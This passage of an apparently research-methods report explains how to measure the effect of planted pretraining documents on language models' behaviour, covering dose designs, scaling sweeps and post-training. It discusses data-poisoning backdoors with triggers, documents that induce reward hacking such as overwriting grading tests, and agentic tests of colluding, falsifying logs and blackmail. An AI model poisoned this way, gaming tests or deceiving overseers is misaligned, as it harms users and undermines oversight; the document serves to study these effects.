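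Each document should be worded differently, because repeating one sentence taught the earlier chatbots' behaviour very poorly. The documents should describe the trait without demonstrating it. For example, a review of the assistant that uses nautical miles can mention the habit but must not quote a reply that gives a distance.

For each assistant, the experimenter writes 200 questions that give the trait a chance to appear, and two replies to each question that are identical except for the trait. The behaviour score is the percentage of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the reply with the trait when the prompt names the assistant. The experimenter also uses a separate set of questions to ask the model what the assistant does. Without these, a low behaviour score could mean either that the model never learned the description or that it learned it but didn't act on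 it.

Some traits are more likely than others even before planting, which adds noise. Banaei and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by pairing documents of the same kind, length and difficulty, then planting one of each pair at random. Here, the experimenter can measure how likely each of the 120 traits is under an existing open model, group the assistants into 20 blocks of six with similar scores, and randomly assign one assistant in each block to each dose.

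The highest dose may still be too low. At 500,000 tokens, it is a thirteenth of what Bordt and Pawelczyk's model was trained on for each fictional subject, although their program was following a target, not looking for the smallest sufficient amount. It also contains fewer documents than the 2,000 to 10,000 at which Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuned models usually came to treat a false claim as true. On the other hand, after 16 copies of a biography, Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model could pick out a missing detail with nearly perfect accuracy when the prompt supplied the rest. Adding 20 assistants with 3,000 documents each and 20 with 10,000 each would settle whether a higher dose is needed. The total would rise to 288,800 documents and 144 million tokens, which is still only 0.07% of the run.

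### The permutation test

The random draw of doses also provides a statistical test. If the documents had no effect on any assistant's score, each assistant would have received the same score at any dose. Randomly reassigning the doses many times while keeping the scores fixed therefore shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

For example, suppose there are six assistants, three with 1,000 planted documents and three with none. The three with planted documents score 58, 61 and 66, and the others score 49, 52 and 55, a difference in means of 9.7 points. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six to label as having planted documents, and only the actual one gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/20, or 5%.

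With 120 assistants there are far too many ways to list, so a computer takes a sample:

1. Before looking at any scores, choose a statistic, such as the mean score at 1,000 documents minus the mean score at zero.
2. Calculate it for the real assignment.
3. Shuffle the six doses within each block and calculate it again. Do this 9,999 times.
4. Count the shuffles, b, in which the statistic is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (1 + b)/10,000.

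The shuffling stays within blocks because it has to follow the same rules as the original draw. The test requires no assumption about the distribution of the noise.

To find the smallest dose with a detectable effect, the experimenter compares 1,000 documents with zero, then 300 with zero, and continues downwards until a comparison shows no significant difference. Fixing this order in advance keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% without a correction for multiple comparisons.

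The smallest effect the design can detect depends on how much scores vary between assistants given the same dose. If their standard deviation is 10 points, the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of 10 × √(2/20), or 3.2 points, and the true effect must be about 10 points for the design to have 90% power. A trend test across all six doses lowers this only to about 9 points, assuming that the effect grows with the logarithm of the dose. That assumption may be wrong. Banaei and colleagues planted scientific papers up to 32 times and found that the gain in each paper's probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. If behaviour also changes in proportion to the dose, nearly all the information about the trend comes from the highest dose.

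### What the never-planted assistants are for

The 20 assistants without documents are a baseline for the other 100. They also reveal spillover, a change in the model's behaviour towards assistants that the documents never mention. A model trained on 28,800 texts about assistants with odd habits may predict odd habits for any named assistant.

Spillover can be larger than the effect under study. Banaei and colleagues planted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs in OLMo 2 1B's 50-billion-token midtraining and compared the result with the developers' run from the same seed. Planting a scientific paper raised its average log-probability by 0.0232 nats per token more than that of its unplanted partner. But papers they never planted also gained 0.0421 because the model had trained on more scientific papers. Comparing the two models on the planted papers alone would have counted both gains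 as the effect of planting.

Spillover that affects all assistants equally cancels out in the within-model comparison. To measure the spillover, the experimenter compares the never-planted assistants' scores in the treated model with their scores in a control model that had no canary documents. This comparison is subject to noise between runs because it uses two of them.

Comparisons with never-planted assistants can't rule out that the model confuses the planted ones with each other. For example, it might attach the habits planted in 1,000 documents to any unfamiliar name. Testing each trait under other assistants' names as well can detect this. If the model prefers nautical miles whichever assistant is answering, it has learned the habit but not which assistant has it.

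Scoring the never-planted traits before training is also worthwhile, in case the groups differ by chance. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's contamination experiment, the effect of early exposure persisted at the lowest and highest numbers of copies but not at those in between. They suspected that the groups of questions had differed from the start. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes memorisation tests on models of up to 405 billion parameters in which one of four random groups of 200 Wikipedia articles was left out of further training, to show how much the models had already memorised.

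### Randomising the insertion time

If the documents about one assistant fall late in the run, its score will reflect recency as well as dose. In Banaei and colleagues' midtraining run, documents from the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

Placing every document at a random point prevents systematic bias, but a small dose can still fall unusually early or late in the run by chance. The average position of 1,000 random documents varies by only about 1% of the run's length, while that of 10 documents varies by about 9%. Banaei and colleagues reduced this variation by balancing placements across tenths of the run. They also avoided the first and last 1% of the run and never put two copies of a document in the same batch.

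To study timing, an experimenter can make it a second random factor. At each dose, ten assistants get all their documents in the first half of the run and ten get theirs in the second half. The permutation test then shuffles the early and late labels within each dose. If only the two highest doses have any effect, the test compares 20 early assistants with 20 late ones, so it can detect a difference of about 10 points. Wei and colleagues needed six separate models for their timing comparison, although those models also covered quarters of the run.

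### What the design leaves out

The permutation test shows how the documents affected one particular model. Using twenty assistants per dose averages out chance differences between individual names and traits, but measuring the variation between seeds requires further runs. A second run should also randomly reassign the doses, so that many assistants move from a high dose to a low one or the reverse.

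The largest difference between a canary and a real claim about AI is that no other text contradicts the canary's arbitrary trait. To introduce some disagreement, the design could add three groups of assistants, with 90%, 75% or 50% of the documents describing one trait and the rest describing its opposite. This would show how quickly the effect weakens as contradiction increases, though the dispute would still be far simpler than the web's disagreements about AI.

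The test also uses named characters rather than the model's own persona, so a good score shows only that the model can play an assistant it has read about when the prompt names it. In self-fulfilling misalignment, the model applies general statements about AI to itself without a name to prompt it. To get closer to this, researchers could randomly assign doses to habits instead of characters. The documents would say that AI assistants in general have habit A or habit B, and the test would ask the model to answer as an AI assistant. Habits with no documents would again be the baseline. Interference is much more likely in this design because every document acts on the same persona.

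Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may depend on each other. There is some risk of this with the 120 planted assistants, and a short version of Bordt and Pawelczyk's dependence test can check for it. The experimenter could train for 100 steps with documents about half the assistants mixed in, and see whether the scores of the other half move. One percent of the tokens in those steps is enough for about 4,200 documents of 500 tokens. Documents about aligned AI and documents about misaligned AI still need separate arms, because they are meant to move the same score in opposite directions and a shared run can't separate their effects.

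Finally, filtering may remove the planted documents before training. Developers remove near-duplicates, and a thousand accounts of one assistant are more likely to look like duplicates than ten are, so this step would cut the highest doses most. Quality filters could also remove the documents. Apertus's developers kept only the top 33% of some web collections, and later only the top 10%. Inserting the documents after all filtering, as Wei and colleagues did, keeps the doses exact. Inserting them earlier shows whether such text would survive in practice, but the surviving documents are no longer a random sample. In that case the experimenter should analyse each assistant by its randomly assigned dose, as clinical trials keep patients who stop taking the drug in their assigned group, and report the number of surviving documents separately.

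## Running a scaling sweep and fitting the trend

Most of the pretraining experiments described so far used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers rarely publish the size of a frontier model, but a trillion parameters is a reasonable round figure, so applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating by a factor of a hundred or more. The usual method is a scaling sweep, in which the experimenter measures the effect at several model sizes, fits a trend, and extends it to frontier scale. The trend is often informative in itself, but the estimate it gives at a trillion parameters usually has a very large error.

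### Choosing what to vary

Sweeps that all go by the name of "scaling" can measure quite different things. A rough formula helps to separate them. For a model with N parameters, T training tokens and d planted documents, suppose that

effect = k + a log N + b log T + c log d

With logarithms to base 10, a is the number of percentage points that the effect gains when the model has ten times as many parameters and nothing else changes. The coefficients b and c do the same for tokens and documents. One would expect b to be negative, because more ordinary text dilutes the documents, and c to be positive. No real effect will follow this formula exactly, but it shows what each design measures:

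| What grows tenfold | What stays the same | Change in the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Tokens, number of documents | a |
| Tokens | Parameters, number of documents | b |
| Documents | Parameters, tokens | c |
| Tokens and documents | Parameters, share of documents | b + c |
| Parameters and tokens | Tokens per parameter, number of documents | a + b |
| All three | Tokens per parameter, share of documents | a + b + c |

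Three sweeps can give correct results that seem to conflict. Suppose that a is 6, b is −6 and c is 5. In a sweep over size alone, the effect grows by 6 points per tenfold increase. If tokens grow in proportion to size and the number of documents stays fixed, the effect doesn't change. If the documents' share of the data stays fixed instead, the effect grows by 5 points.

The right design depends on the forecast. A developer who plans to add one set of documents to larger and larger runs should hold the number of documents fixed. A sweep about self-fulfilling misalignment should instead hold the documents' share of the corpus fixed, because natural text about AI grows with the corpus. Converting one kind of result into the other requires estimating c, which takes several doses at one or more sizes. A full grid of sizes and doses, like Arcadia Alignment's, also shows whether c changes with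 size.

The choice between fixed tokens and fixed tokens per parameter depends partly on the compute budget. Training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes roughly 6NT arithmetic operations, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much compute on the same tokens and a hundred times as much at the same ratio. Fixing the number of tokens therefore takes less compute as models grow, but it gives the small models unusually many tokens per parameter. If all four models in Bordt and Pawelczyk's size series trained on 210 billion tokens, the smallest was trained on about 1,170 tokens per parameter and the largest on 78. That difference could explain part of any trend across such a series.

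A factorial design separates the effects of model size and corpus size. Wei and colleagues used one, training both of their model sizes on both of their corpora. At the same number of copies, the larger models remembered more, while training on the larger corpus weakened memory. So for memorised text, a is positive and b is negative.

Using checkpoints from partway through a run as the sweep over tokens avoids extra training runs, but it measures b + c, because a model halfway through training has seen only half the documents. Its learning rate is also still high.

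### Keeping the outcome away from its limits

The same change in odds produces a smaller change in percentage points near 0 and 100%, which can create or hide a trend. Suppose the documents multiply the odds of a misaligned answer by 2.7 in every model. A model with a baseline rate of 50% then gives misaligned answers 73% of the time, a rise of 23 points. From a baseline of 5% the rise is about 7 points, and from 1% it is less than 2. If larger models start from lower baselines, the effect in percentage points shrinks with size even though the effect on the odds is constant. Fitting the trend to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), removes this distortion and keeps the forecast rate between 0 and 100%. A trend that appears on only one of the two scales is weak evidence that the documents' influence changes with model size.

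Small models have a different problem, since many of them cannot do the task at all. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted 500,000 synthetic maths problems, 0.09% of the training tokens. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the problems raised accuracy on new three-step questions by 65 points, from 8% to 73%. On ten-step questions, where guessing gives 4%, they raised it by only 4 points, from 5% to 9%. Someone who tested only ten-step questions would find almost no effect at this size and might then see a steep rise in larger models.

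The test should therefore include questions of varied difficulty, so that scores on some of them can still rise or fall at every model size. The experimenter can choose these questions from the control models' results alone, before seeing any results from treated models. For a test of AI behaviour, it also helps to ask a separate comprehension question about each scenario, such as which option deceives the user. The sweep can then use only the scenarios for which control models of every size answer that question correctly.

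### What sweeps over size have found

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their combined run at 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, using the same planted material as in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Most effects grew with model size. Planted benchmark answers raised scores more in larger models, and larger models answered more questions about the fictional subjects, though even the smallest could answer some. A planted trigger that made the model repeat its prompt worked even at 179 million parameters.

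The maths problems gave a different pattern. The smallest model, with 179 million parameters, did poorly on even the easiest questions. The 546-million-parameter model did better than the 1.5-billion-parameter control, which had trained without the problems. The skill appeared between those two smaller sizes, at least with this dose and this test. A sweep that stopped at 179 million parameters would have suggested that planting such problems has no effect.

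Description-following is more like the maths problems than the trigger. To act on a statement about AI systems, a model has to understand the statement, recognise that it applies to its own situation and work out what to do. The effect may not show up in models that lack one of these abilities.

Minder and colleagues provide the closest thing to a size trend for an assistant's values. Their smaller run trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and their larger run trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. From the smaller run to the larger, the lead of early comments over late ones grew from about 4 to 19 points on the moral dilemmas and from about 7 to 14 on the harder questions about the constitution. The lead hardly changed on the full set of constitution questions, and resistance to jailbreaks showed no trend. Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments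 may underestimate the effect of early intervention, especially on tests that are hard or unlike the training text.

The test itself could also have caused the growth. The smaller models all made similar choices in the dilemmas and ranked values much as the larger models without early comments did. Perhaps early comments had little influence at that scale, or perhaps the small models understood the dilemmas too poorly for any influence to show. Comprehension questions would help distinguish these explanations.

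The comparison also has only two points, between which size grew 1.8 times and tokens grew 5 times. If the smaller run also had comments in about a tenth of its documents, the number of comments grew 5 times as well. A straight line through two points always fits, so the result depends entirely on what goes on the horizontal axis. Take a future model with a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

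- If the growth came from tokens alone, the early model's lead would be about 47 points.
- If it came from total compute, the lead would be about 80 points.
- If it came from size alone, the lead would be about 172 points, which is impossible, since two percentages can't differ by more than 100.

Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion would separate the effect of model size from that of token count. For each arm, these two extra runs would take about three quarters of the compute of the existing large run in total. Repeating the existing runs with new seeds is at least as urgent, because the growth measured on the dilemmas is only slightly larger than the margin of error that plausible seed noise would produce.

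### A near-constant number of documents

The largest sweep among these studies concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to give a model a hidden behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, with three seeds for each condition. The planted documents linked an artificial trigger to a simple, easily measured change in the output. The number of documents needed was nearly the same at every size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

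In the rough formula, this means a + b is close to zero. Either model size and token count both have little effect, or larger models learn from fewer examples but the extra text they train on cancels that advantage. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smallest models on half and double the usual number of tokens, and the number of documents again determined the outcome. That favours the first explanation, though only over a fourfold range of tokens. Wei and colleagues' results for memorised text favour the second. The difference matters for forecasts because developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. If the number of documents needed stays constant only because two trends cancel, it won't stay constant for those models.

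A broad disposition may not scale like a triggered behaviour. An artificial trigger appears only in the planted documents, so adding ordinary text doesn't contradict what the model learned about it. But ordinary text does contain other accounts of how AI systems behave, which may conflict with the planted ones and become more numerous as the corpus grows. A triggered behaviour also only has to appear when the trigger is present, while a disposition has to show up in situations that look nothing like the planted documents. Finally, a trigger that works at all may work nearly every time, which can make models of different sizes look alike once each has seen enough planted documents.

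Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours and left open whether more complex ones need more data. They also did not test whether the behaviours survive realistic post-training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The result is not evidence that a few hundred documents could change how a frontier assistant generally behaves.

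### Whether small runs rank interventions correctly

To choose between two document sets, an experimenter only needs to know which will work better at frontier scale, not the size of the effect. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small runs lead to the right choice. The team pretrained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter. They used three seeds but stopped most of the repeat runs early. The suite took about 820,000 GPU-hours.

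For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, the winner was the one whose billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests. Comparing 150-million-parameter models instead took roughly 2% of the compute and gave the same winner in about 80% of pairs, which is far better than guessing but still wrong for about 60 pairs.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a trend across sizes. Their standard method has two steps. It first predicts the loss L from the training compute C, and then predicts accuracy from the loss with an S-shaped curve:

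L = A/C^α + E

accuracy = u/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + v

The other letters are constants that the fit estimates. Unlike ranking at a single size, such a fit can in principle predict a crossover, where one corpus overtakes another at some size between the small runs and the target. In practice, none of the eight methods led to better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute. Trends in the data often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues found it difficult to separate real crossovers from noise.

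The two-step method is particularly unsuitable for description-following because it predicts behaviour from the loss. Bordt and Pawelczyk's treated model and its control finished with almost the same loss on held-out text (2.6100 and 2.6088), even though the planted material had changed several behaviours substantially. Any formula that uses only the loss would give the two models nearly the same score. A sweep on description-following should directly fit the difference in behaviour between the treated and control models.

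The 80% figure may also be too optimistic for these experiments. The 25 corpora differ in their sources and in how heavily their makers filtered them, while two arms of a document experiment may differ in 1% of their text. Magnusson and colleagues found that small runs predict best when the differences between corpora are large compared with the noise between seeds. The effect of noise alone is easy to calculate. If the true difference between two arms is D and each arm has one run with standard deviation sd, the probability of ranking them correctly is

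Φ(D/(sd × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an sd of 3 points, a true difference of 6 points gives the right order 92% of the time, and a difference of 2 points only 68%. Crossovers lower both figures.

Some tests also identify the better corpus with much less compute than others. Scores on ARC-Easy, a school science test, predicted the ranking with about a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predicted it hardly better than chance until the models reached the target size. At small sizes, the probability a model gave to the correct answer usually predicted the ranking at least as well as its accuracy did. On two programming tests, using this probability instead of accuracy raised the share of correct predictions from near chance to about 80%. It did not help on two mathematics tests, and close to the target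 size, accuracy often became the better predictor. A behavioural sweep could use probabilities for its smallest models and actual choices for its largest, if at least one size is scored both ways and the two scores agree.

### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

Suppose the experimenter wants a numerical forecast for frontier models. The error of a straight-line forecast depends only on the model sizes and on how far the measured effects scatter around the line, so the sizes in Bordt and Pawelczyk's series make a realistic example. Let s be the standard deviation of that scatter.

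1. The base-10 logarithms of 179 million, 546 million, 1.5 billion and 2.7 billion are 8.25, 8.74, 9.18 and 9.43. Their mean is 8.90.
2. The squared distances of the four values from their mean add up to 0.80.
3. The logarithm of a trillion is 12, which is 3.10 above the mean.
4. The standard error of the line's value there is s × √(1/4 + 3.10²/0.80), or about 3.5s.
5. Four points minus the two numbers that define a line leave two degrees of freedom, for which the 95% multiplier from the t distribution is 4.30. The interval is therefore about ±15s.

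The first term under the root, 1/4, reflects uncertainty in the height of the line and contributes almost nothing. Nearly all the error comes from uncertainty in the slope, because the gap between the largest model and the target is more than twice the gap between the smallest and largest models.

Each measurement in the sweep is the difference between a treated run and a control. If single runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, these differences have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the interval is ±64 points. Almost any effect would be consistent with the data, including a large one in the opposite direction.

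Adding runs helps, but by very different amounts. In this table, every pair consists of one treated run and one control:

| Pairs added to the original four | Standard error | 95% margin | Margin if s is 4.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5s | ±15.0s | ±64 |
| A second pair at 2.7 billion | 3.0s | ±9.5s | ±40 |
| One pair at 13 billion | 2.1s | ±6.6s | ±28 |
| One pair at 70 billion | 1.5s | ±4.6s | ±20 |
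| Two more pairs at each original size | 2.0s | ±4.5s | ±19 |

Even a second pair at an existing size narrows the interval by a third, mostly because a third degree of freedom gives a much better estimate of s. A fifth size at 70 billion parameters also stabilises the slope. In the last row, repeating the small runs gives about the same margin. If every model trains on the same number of tokens, those eight extra pairs need only about a seventh of the compute of the 70-billion-parameter pair.

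Repeating runs is therefore the way to reduce the calculated error that takes the least compute. But the calculation assumes that the effect follows a straight line up to a trillion parameters. Testing that assumption requires runs above 3 billion parameters, such as a single pair at 70 billion.

### Thresholds and changes of sign

The assumption can fail even when the line fits well. If the four models show effects of 2, 4, 5 and 5 points, a straight line misses each value by less than half a point and predicts an effect of about 12 points at a trillion parameters, with a 95% interval from roughly 5 to 20. A curve with a squared term misses each value by less than 0.1 points but predicts an effect of about −11 points, far outside the line's interval. Four models are too few to determine which shape is right, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight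 line.

The effect could plausibly change sign as models get larger, because larger models are probably better both at applying a description to themselves and at recognising fiction, and these abilities push the effect in opposite directions. If the first ability improves mainly among small models and the second mainly among large ones, the effect will rise with model size, then level off and perhaps reverse. Documents that condemn the behaviour they describe could also produce a reversal, if only larger models learn from the condemnation. Experimenters can look for this by measuring each ability separately, for instance by testing at each size whether the model can tell which documents are fictional.

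Thresholds cause the opposite mistake, since a trend fitted below one will be flat. Some thresholds come from the way the test counts success. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes the task 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. Agentic tests have this form, so a sweep should score the individual decisions as well as the final result. If the score for each decision also stays flat and then jumps, the threshold is more likely to be real, and no fit to the smaller models could have predicted it.

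### Predicting a larger run before training it

The best check on a fitted trend is to predict the result of a larger run that was not used in the fit. The experimenter chooses the form of the curve, fits it to the smaller models, and writes down a prediction with an interval before training the larger pair. Both arms must be trained at the larger size. Magnusson and colleagues point out that developers usually validate their methods by training one impressive large model on the data they chose, or by accurately predicting the scores of a few large models. Neither approach shows that the data they rejected would have produced a worse model.

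A held-out run is a demanding test only if the prediction is narrow. With the four original sizes and one pair at each, the 95% interval for a new pair at 13 billion parameters is about ±7.6s, or ±32 points in the running example, so nearly any outcome would count as a success. If s is already known from repeated seeds, the margin falls to about ±15 points. With three pairs at every size, including 13 billion, it is about ±10 points.

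The fit should also beat the simpler forecast that the effect at 13 billion parameters will equal the effect at 2.7 billion. In *DataDecide*, this kind of forecast guided decisions as well as any fitted trend. If the two forecasts differ by less than the margin of error, the larger run can't show that the fitted slope is worth using.

A successful prediction at 13 billion parameters supports the trend over a fivefold increase from the largest fitted model. A trillion-parameter model is about 77 times that size. It is reasonable to trust the trend for another increase of about fivefold and then test it again, since a threshold or reversal could lie anywhere in the remaining range.

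## Carrying every arm through post-training

People use assistants, not base models. A difference between two base models only suggests how assistants built from them would differ, because post-training can shrink, hide or enlarge that difference. Post-training can also reverse it, as perhaps happened with Tice and colleagues' misalignment documents.

### Why an effect in the base model is not enough

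Post-training can shrink a difference between arms by teaching them all the same behaviour. If the models learn that behaviour only for the kinds of prompt that post-training covers, the difference can seem to vanish but remain on other prompts. Post-training can also widen the difference when its examples fit several motives and the documents favour one of them.

Scores can also change because post-training makes a model easier to test. Baines and colleagues trained their largest models from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, about 12 billion of them active for each token. After general instruction training, but before any practice at assigning crews, the model trained on the charter picked the charter's crew in 33% of test cases, compared with 16% for its control. But 26% of the charter model's answers were unreadable, compared with 57% of the control's. Among readable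 answers, the rates were 45% and 37%, so about half of the gap came from the control's worse formatting.

The experimenter can measure persistence by dividing the effect after post-training by the effect before it, using the same test both times. Log-odds are again safer than percentage points. On the Article questions, the gap between Tice's two upsampled models after post-training was 33% of its earlier size in percentage points and 39% in log-odds.

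### Giving every arm the same post-training

The experimenter should settle the whole recipe, including the examples, their order, the learning rate and the number of steps, before testing any base model. Adjusting the recipe until one arm looks good, or stopping each arm at its best checkpoint, gives an arm an advantage unrelated to the documents.

Supervised fine-tuning can use exactly the same tokens in every arm, but reinforcement learning can't, because each model trains on its own outputs. The experimenter can fix the tasks, the rewards, the number of attempts per task and the number of updates, but has to count differences in the outputs as part of the documents' effect. For example, a model that gives honest answers more often will have more honest answers rewarded. The same applies to fine-tuning examples that the models write themselves. In one experiment by Baines and colleagues,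 each model wrote the replies in a tenth of its own fine-tuning data. This protects ordinary chat ability, but it also trains the model further on whatever habits the documents gave it.

Each arm should go through post-training twice, once with the developer's safety data and once without. Leaving the safety data out shows whether the documents' influence survives training on unrelated skills. Including it shows whether the documents add anything to what the developer would do anyway. Write Y(D, S) for a score on which higher is better, where D is 1 if the model trained on the documents and S is 1 if post-training included safety data. Then

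interaction = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

A negative interaction suggests that safety training makes the documents partly redundant, while a positive one suggests that the documents change what the model learns from that training. Both versions of post-training can start from the same document-trained checkpoint, so only the post-training has to run twice.

Branching from one checkpoint also makes it cheap to repeat post-training with new seeds, but those repeats leave out the variation in the document stage. Suppose each arm has m document runs and k post-training runs from each, with standard deviations σ_d and σ_p for the two stages. The difference between two arms then has

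standard error = √(2 × (σ_d²/m + σ_p²/(mk)))

If both standard deviations are 3 points, one run of each stage gives a standard error of 6.0 points. Repeating only the post-training five times reduces it to 4.6. Two document runs with one post-training run each reduce it to 4.2.

The experimenter should test every arm at several points during post-training. If an agentic test shows no effect at the end, reinforcement learning may have removed an effect, or the documents may never have produced one. Base models can't do most agentic tasks, so the first useful agentic comparison comes after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning.

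### Reasoning training without safety data

In March 2026, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI ran the test closest to frontier practice. They took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice's documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on as many documents about misaligned AI, while the third skipped this stage. They added no replay data. All three versions then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. This training included no safety data, which could have strengthened or masked the documents' effect. The three models finished with similar scores on difficult science questions and programming problems.

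On Tice's multiple-choice questions, the alignment arm did best and the misalignment arm worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were even smaller on the Textbook questions, which are slightly less closely related to the documents.

The order did not hold across seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The two document-trained models scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on alignment documents did better in a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misalignment documents did better on a set of dilemmas about long-term human well-being. Both did at least as well on all seven tests as the model trained without either set of documents.

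The agentic tests measured secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks. Averaged over these tests, the three models did not differ significantly. The alignment arm was best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but worst on a task that involved checking a long document.

According to the post's summary, the effects of misalignment documents tend to disappear after reasoning training. This overstates the result on the original questions, where the misalignment arm still ranked last. The results better fit an effect that weakens as the test becomes less similar to the documents.

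Korbak and colleagues call the results preliminary and list several reasons another version might work better. They tried only one kind of document, 340 million tokens may be too few, and documents added earlier might have a more lasting influence. They also did not check whether the documents taught the models to recognise tests, which could raise scores without making the models more aligned.

The team that made the documents read the results more favourably. They stressed that the differences on the original questions and in some chat settings had survived heavy reinforcement learning, and that both kinds of document had helped on some of the agentic tests their data targeted most clearly. They had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and expected that better documents could do much more for agents. But they agreed that most of the benefit seemed to come from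 making alignment concepts more prominent in the model, rather than from giving it a particular character.

That concession matters for self-fulfilling misalignment because, if accounts of treacherous AI improve behaviour about as much as accounts of trustworthy AI, the subject of the documents affects behaviour more than the conduct they describe. It also weakens one explanation of Tice's reversal, that exposure to bad behaviour gives safety training a clearer target, because these models had no safety training. However, the experiment had no arm with neutral documents, so some of the improvement over the untreated model may have come from 340 million tokens of extra training on well-written prose.

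Hu, Wright and colleagues found a year earlier, in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), that documents discussing reward hacking without demonstrating it made a model more prone to it. Post-training similar to that of a production model removed the most severe behaviour, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program, but slight increases in milder reward hacking remained.

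### Fine-tuning examples that contradict the documents

Baines and colleagues looked for the conditions under which later training overrides documents. Their best-known result, the charter model's fall from 90% to 13% in the invented trading world, comes from the treated arm alone, so it doesn't show how much of the documents' effect was left. Adding the controls, which trained on ordinary text and then on the same examples, gives the following percentages of test cases in which each model picked the charter's crew:

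| Starting model and document tokens | Charter model, ambiguous examples | Control, ambiguous examples | Charter model, 2% profit examples | Control, 2% profit examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million | 65 | 22 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | 75 | 43 | 5 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 90 | 37 | 13 | 5 |

The controls also moved towards profit, so part of the fall from 90% to 13% has nothing to do with midtraining. Even so, the documents' effect shrank from 53 points to 8 in the largest model and disappeared in the two smaller ones. After the conflicting examples, a version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on a billion document tokens followed the charter 17% of the time, only 4 points more than the version trained on 190 million.

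The one exception was the GLM model trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks, which still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time after 2% of its examples favoured the charter, compared with 9% for the control. The documents multiplied the odds of choosing the cheapest crew by about 9 both before and after the conflicting examples. The same comparison in the 27-billion-parameter model gave 17% and 11%, so this resistance may be specific to one run.

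The size of the conflicting dose depends on how it is counted. Baines and colleagues give it as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in a third, though they consistently report 164 examples out of 8,192. At the stated length of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, these examples contain between 49,000 and 197,000 tokens, so 45,000 is slightly too low. Fine-tuning made two passes over the examples, so the other two figures could be the counts for one pass and for two, but the paper doesn't confirm this. The loss also covered only the assistant's replies, which make up about 2% of each example, so the model learned to predict only about 1,000 to 4,000 distinct tokens of conflicting answers.

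The conflicting data was stronger evidence than its 2% share suggests. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives, so every example that showed which motive should decide contradicted the documents. Another mix, with 80% ambiguous examples, 10% favouring the charter and 10% favouring profit, removed most of the documents' effect even though its evidence was balanced. Once fine-tuning provides any direct evidence about how to choose, the model seems to rely on it instead of the documents.

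The profit examples also changed how the model traded off rules against money. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the charter model kept choosing the charter's crew as that crew's price rose. After the 2% of profit examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose. At test time, only giving models the full rules clearly helped; reminding them that they were AI dispatchers or telling them to follow the charter by name did not.

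Most of these results come from one training run per cell, but the controls allow a rough estimate of the noise. The 27-billion-parameter model had four controls, each trained on a different amount of ordinary text. After ambiguous fine-tuning, they followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, a standard deviation of about 8 points. The standard deviation at 12 billion parameters was about 5 points. If the amount of ordinary text makes no difference, all of this variation is noise between runs. A gap of 53 points is far larger than that noise, but many of the smaller differences in the paper are not.

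### Reinforcement learning and undemonstrated rules

For reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues grafted the document training onto Gemma 4, a public chat model with 26 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the charter graft followed the charter 40% of the time and its control did so 20% of the time. Those figures come from the full results and make a gap of 20 points, but the paper's text gives the gap as 34. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew. With reasoning, the charter graft started moderately ahead of its control and lost a little of that lead over 256 steps. This comparison is weaker than the others because the charter graft had 190 million document tokens and the control's training was matched to only 50 million.

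It is unclear why the method matters. One guess is that comparing prices was easier for the chat model than applying the charter, and reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases strengthened that habit because it already earned reward. Making prices harder to compute could test this.

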